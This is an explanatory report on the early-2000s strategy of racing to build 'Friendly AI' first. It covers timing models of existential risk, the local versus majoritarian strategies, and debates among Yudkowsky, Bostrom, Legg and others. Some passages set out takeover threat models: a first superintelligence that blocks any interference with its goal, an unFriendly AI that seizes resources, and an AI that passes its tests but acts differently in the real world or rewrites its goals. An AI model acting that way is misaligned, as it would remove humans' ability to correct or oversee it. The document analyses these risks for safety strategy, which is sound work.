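# The Race to Build Friendly AI: Whether It Can Be Won and What Winning Would Take

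## What the race is and what would count as winning

The race to build Friendly AI is a strategy for surviving the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. A small group of researchers and writers worked it out around 2000. They expected somebody to build, sooner or later, a machine that could outthink any human, and they thought most ways of building one would end in disaster. Their plan was to build a safe one first, which meant finishing before any careless project did and before some other catastrophe, such as a war with new kinds of weapons, ended the effort.

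Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, set out the idea at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he co-founded in 2000 that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, developed much of the theory. In 2005 he started the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity until Oxford closed it in 2024. Three companies matter later in this report. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

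### The terms

AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can do. A program that only plays chess does not have it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that is far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He does not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, since nobody can hold a conversation with it.

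An intelligence explosion would carry a machine from the first level to the second. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements until it far surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom thought the final stage might take days rather than years. The Singularity Institute was a little more guarded in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Every improvement makes the AI a better researcher, which speeds up progress, but the easy improvements run out first, which slows it down. The Institute expected the first effect to outweigh the second, and much of the argument about racing depends on whether it was right.

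An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied this concept, taken from Bostrom, to AI. It defines Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The capital F distinguishes the term from ordinary friendliness. A Friendly AI need not be personable, or even conscious, according to the entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong. Most people now say "aligned AI" instead.

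An unFriendly AI is one whose goals would lead to catastrophe, even if it bears no ill will toward anybody. The standard example, repeated in the wiki's entry *Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence*, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. People need energy and matter to stay alive, and the machine would use both to make paperclips. The whole strategy depends on a premise stated in the same entry, that almost any powerful AGI will be lethal unless its makers specifically design it to be benevolent. If ordinary engineering usually produces a harmless AGI, there is much less reason to hurry.

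### Three races under one name

Yudkowsky's 2001 paper compares Friendly AI with other technologies, with the growth of computing power, and with unFriendly AI. These are three races with different opponents, and a person can win one while losing another, though later discussion often treated them as a single race.

The most familiar contest is between a safety-minded project and other developers. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about it in 2001. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the job, so a careless rival would save little time by skipping it, and differences in money or talent would matter more. He made an exception for a world with a great excess of computing power, where crude methods such as artificial evolution would work and safety would become the largest part of the work. He thought humanity might survive ten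 leading projects in that world, "but not a hundred". By 2010 the Institute was warning of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. A safety-minded project also has to get the machine's goals right. If it finishes two years ahead of everyone but switches on a machine with the wrong goals, everybody still dies.

The race to build AI is also a race against other disasters. The main worry at the start was nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which some forecasters in 1999 expected soon. Bostrom thought the order of arrival mattered because a superintelligence that came first could help remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. But even if AI comes first, humanity loses the race between developers if a reckless company builds it.

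The third contest sets safety research against capability research, and it has no visible finish line. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human level that sinks slowly as computers get faster. The best existing projects are peaks below the line, and somebody builds AI when it touches the highest peak. With enough computing power, he thought, any good hacker might build AI, or somebody might build it by accident. Faster computers do not reduce the intelligence needed to invent a working theory of Friendliness, because they do not supply understanding. Hardware progress alone therefore brings AI nearer every year without making the safety problem easier. A victory here can also be hollow, because theorists might publish a complete and correct theory in time and the leading laboratory might ignore it to avoid a six-month delay.

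These contests can also conflict. A project that wants to beat its rivals has to learn how to build powerful AI, and if what it learns leaks, capability research speeds up everywhere.

### As fast as possible, or before other people

People who argue about the plan online have had to distinguish two meanings of "race." It can mean trying to reach a goal as fast as possible, as medical researchers do with a vaccine, or trying to reach it before anyone else, as two firms do with a patent. Someone racing in the vaccine sense is glad when another team finishes early, whereas someone racing for a patent loses and so has good reason to keep secrets. The first kind of racer can share results, and can support a ban on unsafe superintelligence while working on a safe design.

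Both meanings appear in the founding texts. When Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", he was thinking of a race against other disasters, not human opponents. Yudkowsky did consider rivals when he discussed slowing a new AI's growth so that its programmers could keep up with it, and he said the slowdown must not last long enough for an indifferent project to overtake. The more recent paper *Against racing to AGI* deals only with the competitive meaning. It describes the view that powerful nations serve their own interest by building AGI before their competitors do, and it argues that such a contest would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed.

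Defenders of the cooperative meaning say that even the best regulation can only delay dangerous AI, and that a permanent solution has to come from technical research. They therefore want that research to go as fast as possible, alongside efforts to ban dangerous AI. Critics reply that "Friendly AI must come before unFriendly AI" is a statement about order, which a long halt followed by slow, public work would satisfy as well as a sprint would. It doesn't imply that building the AI should be the first plan, or specify who should build it. The critics seem right about this, but the point helps them only if a long halt is possible. The cooperative meaning is also hard to maintain in practice, because a team that trusts nobody else to build the AI is competing with other people, whatever its stated motives.

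When laboratories compete, each one's best speed depends on what the others do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two laboratories would prefer that both go slowly, but each would rather rush than be the only one going slowly. If both rush, neither gains by slowing down alone, so they are stuck in an equilibrium that neither likes.

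### What each outcome is worth

The early argument ranked Friendly AI as the best of three futures, a world without AI second, and unFriendly AI last. The gaps between them mattered more than the order. Most people in the debate thought the gap between no AI and unFriendly AI was far larger than the gap between no AI and Friendly AI, at least if "no AI" meant "no AI yet". A civilisation can still build Friendly AI after a delay, but not after extinction. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the probability of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of that future, which is far more than a century of delay would take away.

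A little algebra brings out what follows. Let F, N and U stand for the value of Friendly AI, no AI and unFriendly AI, and let p be the chance that a project's AI turns out Friendly. Building it beats having no AI when

pF + (1 − p)U > N, that is, when p > (N − U)/(F − U).

If the drop from N to U is nine times the climb from N to F, the project's builders need to be more than 90% sure of reaching F before going ahead. Below that threshold, the ranking favors leaving AI alone.

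It became an argument for racing only when Bostrom added the premise that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later. In that case, the alternative to a project's AI is somebody else's AI, with some chance r of being Friendly, rather than no AI at all. The project no longer needs to be nearly certain of success. It should go ahead if its own chance p is greater than r. A project with a 20% chance of success should therefore proceed if its rival's chance is 10%, even though it will probably destroy the world.

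People are not good judges of that. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) looks back on a plan he had opposed since 2004. In the comments, another participant suggests that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to anyway, it might be right for a group with a real solution to do it first. Wei Dai declines to endorse even that, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. In the terms used above, every project puts its own p too high and its rival's r too low, so two projects can each conclude that they must go first.

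Bostrom (2026) has since challenged the ranking from the opposite side. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would be best for people who are already alive. Without superintelligence all of them will die, so he likens building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the formula, he has lowered N, which lowers the threshold for p. He acknowledges that the result depends on leaving out future generations, and the forum version of the paper notes that he set aside the question of what would minimise existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

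### Four conditions for winning

To win, a project must finish before its rivals, its AI must be safe, the project must know that the AI is safe before releasing it, and someone or something must keep others from building unsafe AI afterwards. A project with a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones, has a 24% chance of winning.

Arriving first matters because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, the first superintelligence might have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its main goal. Whether it has a rival depends on how fast AI advances in the final stage before superintelligence. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's argument that under steady progress, a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress accelerates sharply, the leader can get many effective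 years ahead, making second place worth almost nothing. Under steadier growth, several powerful AIs would exist at about the same time, and the leader would have to coexist with the others.

The difference between being safe and being known to be safe has complicated even the definition of Friendly AI. In 2009, editors of LessWrong's wiki page on Friendly AI argued over whether good effects on humanity were enough for an AI to qualify. One objected that the design should make those effects highly probable in advance. Another, Vladimir Nesov, restored the old wording, arguing that the impossibility of achieving Friendly AI by luck was a conclusion and didn't belong in the definition. The discussion then turned to an AI that begins by flipping a fair coin, then destroys humanity if it lands heads or goes off to solve a mathematical problem if it lands tails, and whether that AI would count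 as Friendly if the coin landed tails.

A definition of winning could include or exclude success by luck, but a developer has to decide whether to run a design before seeing the outcome, and one who can tell a safe design from an unsafe one can hold the unsafe one back. Wei Dai doubts that a small team working fast and in secret could ever tell. He compares the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs that the whole field was free to check, and years later someone has found that an assumption was wrong. The participant arguing with him replies that experts can know a system is secure against a stated class of attacks, given stated mathematical assumptions, and that other people's overconfidence does not show otherwise. That is a fair point, but cryptographers earned their confidence through years of open attack by strangers, which a hurried, secret project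 would not have. Checking takes time and openness gives the design to competitors, so a project that works to learn whether its design is safe becomes less likely to arrive first.

The last condition is easy to forget because an ordinary race ends at the finish. Yudkowsky compared a world of many independent AIs to turning over cards from a deck until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred is about 63%. A single act of sabotage would not help for long. Wei Dai considers the proposal that a safe AI burn all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and replies that everyone would start building new ones the next day. In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that a Friendly AI would become something like an operating system for the Solar System. It would leave people free to do what they liked with their own property until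 they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

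## The race against other disasters

The earliest version of the plan was a race against disaster rather than against another laboratory. Yudkowsky argued for it in March 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical technology. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass human intelligence was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. At the earliest, the war might come in 2003 and the AI in 2006. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quoted these figures in order to dispute them. In both scenarios the war came before the AI, and the plan was meant to reverse that order.

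On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a book-length plan for reaching the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human, with a target date of 2010. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. He estimated that if the world carried on at its current pace and no other breakthrough intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. He thought money and effort could close the ten-year gap between nanotechnology and AI, because AI was easy to invest in, but that nobody could close the thirty-year gap between nanotechnology and copying minds. He therefore chose AI, to be built by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005.

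Yudkowsky doubted that any private team could work fast enough, so he wanted volunteers to write the core software in public and an industry to grow up around it. He also proposed storing AI research for survivors to find if the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war. He expected the survivors, perhaps in Australia, to rebuild within ten to fifty years and face the same problem again. A note in the April 2001 version calls much of the document obsolete. The new Singularity Institute planned to have a private research team design the AI instead of developing it in the open.

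The AI in this plan did not have to be Friendly. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that humanity was in no position to be picky, and in *Re: purpose of AIs* (December 1999) he gave "ending human history before it gets ugly" as part of AI's purpose. He called humanity's likely treatment by superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip" (quoted in Billy Brown, 1999, *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*), but he thought this offered about ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. He later changed his mind about how much care building AI needed, and he now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

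People on the list objected at once. One of them, den Otter, thought that superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, not less, as Yudkowsky believed. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", he said, whereas a superintelligence would have everyone at its mercy. He said a rational person would do almost anything to delay superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself, and would move to Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in the same thread that if everyone held out to be first, they would all sabotage one another. A superintelligence might at least turn out benevolent, whereas self-copying nanomachines could not choose to spare anyone. He concluded that people should build AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

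The milder objection, Brown's view that humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies without an early AI, weakened Yudkowsky's argument more. His conclusion follows easily if the alternative to AI is near-certain death, because almost any gamble is then an improvement. But if people would probably survive anyway, it matters a great deal how likely the AI is to be hostile.

Bostrom put the argument more carefully in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He granted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but said people would have to face them eventually. Facing them early would help with the other risks, because a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed an "AI Nanny", a general AI that would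 watch over humanity while people developed nanotechnology and other dangerous tools.

### State risk and step risk

Most later work on the question uses terms from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk is the danger per year of being in some condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. A step risk is the danger per advance made, such as switching on the first superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, stresses that only state risk accumulates with time. Suppose humanity must carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying it. The total risk is about 10% whether the experiments take ten years or fifty. A state risk of 1% a year also comes to about 10% over ten years, but about 39% over fifty.

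In these terms, a world without superintelligence carries a state risk, and building superintelligence is a dangerous step that ends the state risk if it succeeds. When Bostrom remarks that people must face the danger of superintelligence sooner or later, he treats the danger of that step as fixed. If it is fixed, waiting only prolongs the state risk, so people should take the step at once.

This reasoning assumes that the yearly risk from other disasters is high, that a safe AI would remove it, and that waiting would not make the AI much safer. A small change in any of these assumptions can change the conclusion from building now to waiting for decades.

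### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns the trade-off into a short calculation. Let d be the hazard rate from everything except AI, meaning the chance per year that some other disaster destroys humanity, given that none has yet. Let p(t) be the chance that an AI built t years from now causes a catastrophe. Humanity reaches a good future if it survives the wait and the AI then works, which has the probability

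e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t)).

Suppose the AI risk would be 20% today and falls by about 5% of its current value each year as research proceeds, so that p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t). A little more waiting lowers the AI risk at a rate of 0.05p a year. It costs d(1 − p) a year, the chance that another disaster destroys a world in which the AI would have worked. The best moment to build comes when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

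0.05p = d(1 − p), that is, when p = d/(0.05 + d).

If the AI risk is already below that level today, the best wait is zero.

| Risk from other disasters, per year | Build once AI risk is at or below | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 184 years | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 46 years | 94% |
| 0.2% | 3.8% | 33 years | 90% |
| 1% | 16.7% | under 4 years | just over 80% |
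| 8% | 61.5% | none | 80% |

Building at once gives an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row. If other risks are 0.2% a year, waiting 33 years raises that chance to 90%, but if they are 8% a year, the same wait cuts it to about 7%. Building at once becomes the better choice when other risks exceed 1.25% a year.

Spreading Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of a 70% chance of failure evenly over the years to 2015 gives a yearly hazard of roughly 8%. This probably overstates the outside danger, because his 30% chance of success accounted for everything that could go wrong, including a hostile AI. If the 30% already includes a 50% risk from AI, he gave humanity a 60% chance of reaching AI, and the yearly hazard falls to about 3.4%. At that rate, with an AI risk that starts at 50% and improves at the same pace as before, the best plan would have been to wait about four years. Dividing 8% by ten changes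 the advice from building now to waiting seven years, so this example contradicts his claim in the Plan that getting such quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough for unambiguous advice.

The outside risk affects the answer most. In the 33-year case, doubling the speed of safety progress shortens the wait to 23 years, and halving it lengthens the wait only to 40. Building at once becomes the best choice only if safety progress falls below 0.8% a year. Raising the initial AI risk from 20% to 50% adds 18 years to the wait. Only the part of the outside risk that a safe AI would remove counts in favour of hurrying. If it would remove half of a 0.2% yearly risk, the best wait is 46 years, the same as if it would remove all of a 0.1% risk.

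*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also implies that rival governments may build AI too soon. A government that fears war cares about its own survival, so it sets d higher than humanity as a whole should. In the example, the best course for humanity was to wait 33 years, but a government that put its own yearly chance of destruction at 2% would build immediately, accepting a 20% chance of catastrophe for everyone. Publishing a safety technique can therefore increase the total danger if it makes AI just safe enough for a frightened government to deploy.

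### How the assumptions have held up

The year 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war, and nobody has built the weapons. Survival alone would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky's estimate, since anyone who looks back on a forecast of extinction has survived it. His forecast of when nanotechnology would arrive doesn't have this problem. He started from a 2015 date that *Wired* had attributed to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, and gave a 95% chance that the technology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. He put the even-odds date at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier. The technology had not arrived by the end of 2020, an outcome to which he had given at most a 5% chance.

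Yudkowsky was also wrong about AI, since no machine improved itself past humanity in 2020. In 2022, McAleese judged GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, far too limited to be a major existential risk. But AI has come much closer to meeting its predicted date than nanotechnology has. Yudkowsky had wanted AI to come before nanotechnology instead of after it, and the order reversed without his plan.

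The estimate had another weakness from the start. "I find it difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos," he wrote in the Plan, and he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one. He argued mostly by comparison with nuclear weapons, which have built-in limits that make war less likely and that he thought nanoweapons would lack. The comparison is a reason to worry about nanoweapons if they arrive, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 8% a year or any particular date.

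Advocates of hurrying can point to other dangers. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that biotechnology could make superintelligence irrelevant, since one capable and zealous person might be enough to cause human extinction first. Natural risks are too small to matter here. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all of them together, shown in the top row of the table. The 0.2% annual risk in the worked example is two thousand times higher and amounts to an 18% chance of extinction over a century. A person can believe that engineered diseases are very dangerous and still put the risk well below the 1.25% a year at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

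The outside risk may also depend on the race. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* predicts that specialised software, well short of superintelligence, will help dangerous biotechnology spread. Bostrom (2026) thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he mentions bioweapons, drone swarms and war between great powers. These risks make it dangerous to wait just short of superintelligence. They are also a reason not to hurry to that point, because the racers create part of the outside risk, d, which the formula treats as independent of what they do.

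The assumption that a safe AI would remove the other risks often rests on a definition. McAleese reasons that an aligned superintelligence would by definition be harmless, and powerful enough to eliminate every further risk. But an AI might be harmless without being that powerful. It might design a vaccine in an afternoon and still depend on factories to make it and on people to take it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which urges people to prepare now for many challenges besides alignment, considers the objection that they should work on alignment alone and leave the rest to the AI. That could be good advice about problems that arise after superintelligence, but it would not help against a pathogen released two years before.

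We know least about how fast waiting makes AI safer. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile as long as all other risks together add less than about 1% a year. If the only other risks were natural ones, a year of delay would remove ten thousand times more risk than it added. He calls the estimates very uncertain, and nobody has a good way to check them. Early researchers may spend years on designs that resemble nothing anyone eventually builds, in which case delay would barely reduce the risk.

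### When a delay does the most good

Bostrom (2026) builds his timing model around this last point. Until an AGI exists, safety researchers can work only on its weaker predecessors. Once it is ready, they can test it and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that the easy gains run out. A month of delay soon after the system is ready therefore adds more safety than a month of delay earlier on. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios it is best to pause for months or a few years just before full deployment, and in some of these it is also best to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

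In one version of the model, developers also run safety tests and launch when the results look good enough, rather than on a date fixed in advance. The assumed tests can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. In the worked example, that is the difference between building now and having already waited almost 14 years.

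Bostrom's results favour speed mainly because he considers only people now alive, which makes ordinary death the background danger. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, equivalent to a 2.5% risk of death each year, and that a successful superintelligence would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their expected years of life at any risk of annihilation below 97%. Under his formula, the best choice is to launch immediately with the AI risk from the worked example, 20% and falling by 5% a year, and to wait about nine years if the initial risk is 50%.

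Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would use the much smaller risk of extinction from other causes in the formula, and would wait for decades. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view if they lowered existential risk. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore use the same formula and disagree about whether to hurry or wait.

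Economists have studied the broader question of whether faster technological progress makes humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting progress is not safe if risky technology already exists. Growth can speed up the discovery of remedies, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), adds that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology.

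The case for speed is weaker for step risks. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged if danger rises only in proportion to the pace. If doubling the pace more than doubles the danger per year, going faster adds risk, and there may be a best speed that humanity should not exceed. That speed is above zero as long as any state risk remains.

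This is not a case for racing to AI. The 2024 version is about all sectors accelerating together, so that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. A race to superintelligence speeds up one technology, and the main hope for making it safe is research that may take longer than the racers allow.

By 2026 AI had also become a source of state risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops only the second. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise assumes that AI systems already too capable for existing safety methods remain dangerous while development is paused. In 1999 Yudkowsky could treat the danger of waiting as separate from the danger of AI, but some of the danger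 of waiting now comes from AI already in use, and a pause reduces that danger only if safety research continues.

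## The argument for building Friendly AI first

In 1999 Yudkowsky was willing to accept a superintelligence of unknown character because he thought the alternatives were worse. He abandoned that view in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes working out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done, and concluding that the risk he had argued for taking would have killed him. He had been writing about Friendly AI for some time by then, but had believed only in theory that the project could fail.

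From then on, careless AI was the main danger, and the Singularity Institute's case for building a Friendly one came to rest on five premises:

1. Somebody will eventually build an AI far more capable than people.
2. It will be unFriendly unless its makers take great care to design it otherwise.
3. The first such AI will decide what happens to humanity.
4. A small group can work out how to make an AI Friendly before anyone builds an unFriendly one.
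5. No other strategy would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

The Institute's writers spread this argument over many essays, which annoyed their critics. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear logical argument and had to construct one himself. It is also possible to accept some of the premises without accepting the whole argument. Someone can believe that powerful AI is coming, that it will probably be unFriendly and that the first one will determine the outcome, and still think that a small team of theorists has no hope of building a Friendly one first.

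### Local and majoritarian strategies

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) explained why he put his hopes in a small team. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a particular task.

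He dismissed unanimous strategies as impossible. Majoritarian ones sometimes work, but they take decades, enormous effort and some luck. Their odds look better than they are because history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

Which kind of strategy can work depends on what powerful AIs turn out to be like, and nobody gets to choose that.

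| What powerful AIs are like | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|
| No single AI can do catastrophic damage, and a Friendly majority can hold off an unFriendly minority | Most developers |
| The first AI past some threshold can either wipe out humanity or protect it from later AIs | One group, at the first attempt |
| A single unFriendly AI can wipe out humanity even when Friendly ones already exist | Every developer, every time |

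If a good outcome requires most developers to build Friendly AI, ordinary policy might be enough. Most researchers do not want to build an unFriendly AI, so they would copy one another's successes, and a law could make them report their safety methods or pay for the damage their AIs cause. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI past the threshold would decide the outcome. Fewer people would then have to cooperate, but the technical problem would be extremely difficult because the group building that AI would have to get everything right the first time.

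He admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sudden jump in AI's abilities was, so he also argued from the consequences of being wrong. If people plan for gradual progress and the first AI leaps ahead, their plan fails and everyone dies. If they plan for a leap and progress is gradual, they still have their technical work and can switch to persuading the majority.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a group can start with the local strategy and switch to a majoritarian one later. Yudkowsky himself says that a majoritarian movement takes decades, so a group that spends twenty years on mathematics before discovering that it needs one has lost twenty years. The local strategy has also become more expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than a hundred million dollars.

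### Whether somebody will build it, and what it will be like

Yudkowsky found it implausible that humanity would survive for thousands or millions of years without any mind ever exceeding the present human limit. Over that length of time it is hard to disagree with him, but his argument supports a race only when combined with a forecast that powerful AI is coming fairly soon. If it were two centuries away, slowly building a political movement would be a better use of effort.

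He also thought that giving up a technology usually requires unanimity, because one holdout can build it. That is true if a few clever people could write the AI on ordinary computers. But if building it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a halt requires agreement only from the governments and companies that control the chips, which makes it a majoritarian strategy or something even easier.

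The claim that powerful AI will be unFriendly by default rests mainly on the resource argument behind the paperclip example. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom extend that argument to almost any final goal, even an innocent one like solving a mathematical problem. They add that people might be unable to bargain with a superintelligence, just as chimpanzees cannot bargain with humans.

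The argument shows that most goals are dangerous if a superintelligence pursues them without limit, but not that developers will pick one of them. Developers do not pick at random, because they test their systems and throw out the ones that behave badly. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far they can trust these tests.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky discussed the limits of testing an AI in simulation at a meeting about the strategy of the Institute, which had been renamed MIRI earlier that year (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*). He said that if a barrel's contents never change and a thousand draws go well, he would put the chance of the next draw going wrong below one in a thousand. But running an AI's policy ten thousand times in simulation and then once in the real world is different, because the real-world trial does not come from the same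 barrel. A superintelligence would change many conditions that its developers had never been able to vary, and each time it rewrote itself it might permanently alter its goals.

Two other people at the meeting were unconvinced. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, observed that no small core of the brain makes its decisions alone, and he doubted that a system with a long record of good choices would suddenly make a catastrophic one. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of Anthropic, doubted that an AI would have to be dangerous just because it contained a visual system that had learned statistically and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky largely agreed about the visual system. He was happy to put well-understood learning algorithms inside a Friendly AI as long as they only formed beliefs about the world and did not make decisions, especially about how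 the AI should modify itself.

They disagreed more about whether safety has to be in the design from the beginning. Yudkowsky thought that people could salvage parts from a powerful AI built without regard to safety, but probably could not add Friendliness to the whole. Steinhardt thought it was a matter of degree, and that the more technical research people did, the later developers could add safety. If Steinhardt was right, a safety group does not need to build the first AI, or any AI, as long as it can produce a method that works on other people's designs and persuade them to use it.

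### Whether the first AI settles the matter

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI project would outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations that spread from one firm to another, as most technology does, so that no single project would. Yudkowsky expected one project to find the insights that let its AI improve itself, and to leave everyone else far behind.

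His 2006 chapter uses human evolution as a precedent. Chimpanzees are very close relatives of ours, but humans ended up with all the technology because their ancestors crossed a few thresholds slightly earlier. The comparison shows that a small difference in minds can lead to an enormous difference in power. It is a weaker guide to a contest between laboratories, because a company that falls six months behind can read its rival's research papers, hire its engineers or steal its plans, and chimpanzees had no such ways to catch up with humans.

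### The exchange of September 2008

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls other AGI researchers telling him that projects that did not care about safety would beat anyone who delayed development to work on it. He had once said similar things himself. He suspected that these researchers could vividly imagine reading about a rival's triumph in the newspapers, but not making a mistake that killed six billion people. A project might be the best of all those available and still kill everyone, because being better than the others does not make it safe. He resolved not to go ahead until he knew that it was safe to do so.

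Shane Legg, a researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments. He understood the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness first, and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought people working on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that worked in that order was unlikely to be first.

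Vladimir Nesov answered that reaching an outcome sooner is worth nothing unless the outcome is better. If the plan is to launch only an AI known to be Friendly, skipping the work on Friendliness leads to a different outcome, not to the same one sooner. He allowed that people might learn something by thinking about how to build an AGI, provided they treated it as study and not as an attempt to build one.

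Yudkowsky objected to the idea of two stages. He wrote that Friendliness research is AGI research in which large parts of the design space are off limits because they are unstable, and that a Friendly AI is not an ordinary AGI with a module for doing the right thing. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall that people either get over or don't, however little time they have. He said researchers have to put their rivals and the time pressure out of their minds to see what solving the problem requires, because in practice they won't attend to both, though in theory they could.

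Legg thought this description strengthened his own point. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many around the world, and it was working on a harder problem than the others while allowing itself fewer methods. Legg thought it would probably not be first, and that if it wasn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts. If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred a machine that would *probably* kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He aimed to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since it was likely to be the one that mattered.

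Nesov then conceded that if doom were 99.9% likely, anyone who knew their plan had a better than 1% chance of working should use it, even if it involved superintelligent lobsters. But he asked how Legg could know that his plan had even that much chance and was not wishful thinking.

By this point both men would gamble if they had to, but they disagreed about whether anyone could tell a 1% chance from no chance without first having a theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's advice about ignoring the clock does not settle that disagreement or really answer Legg. It may well be good advice for a mathematician working on the theory, but whoever decides whether that work is the right thing to do has to consider how much time is left.

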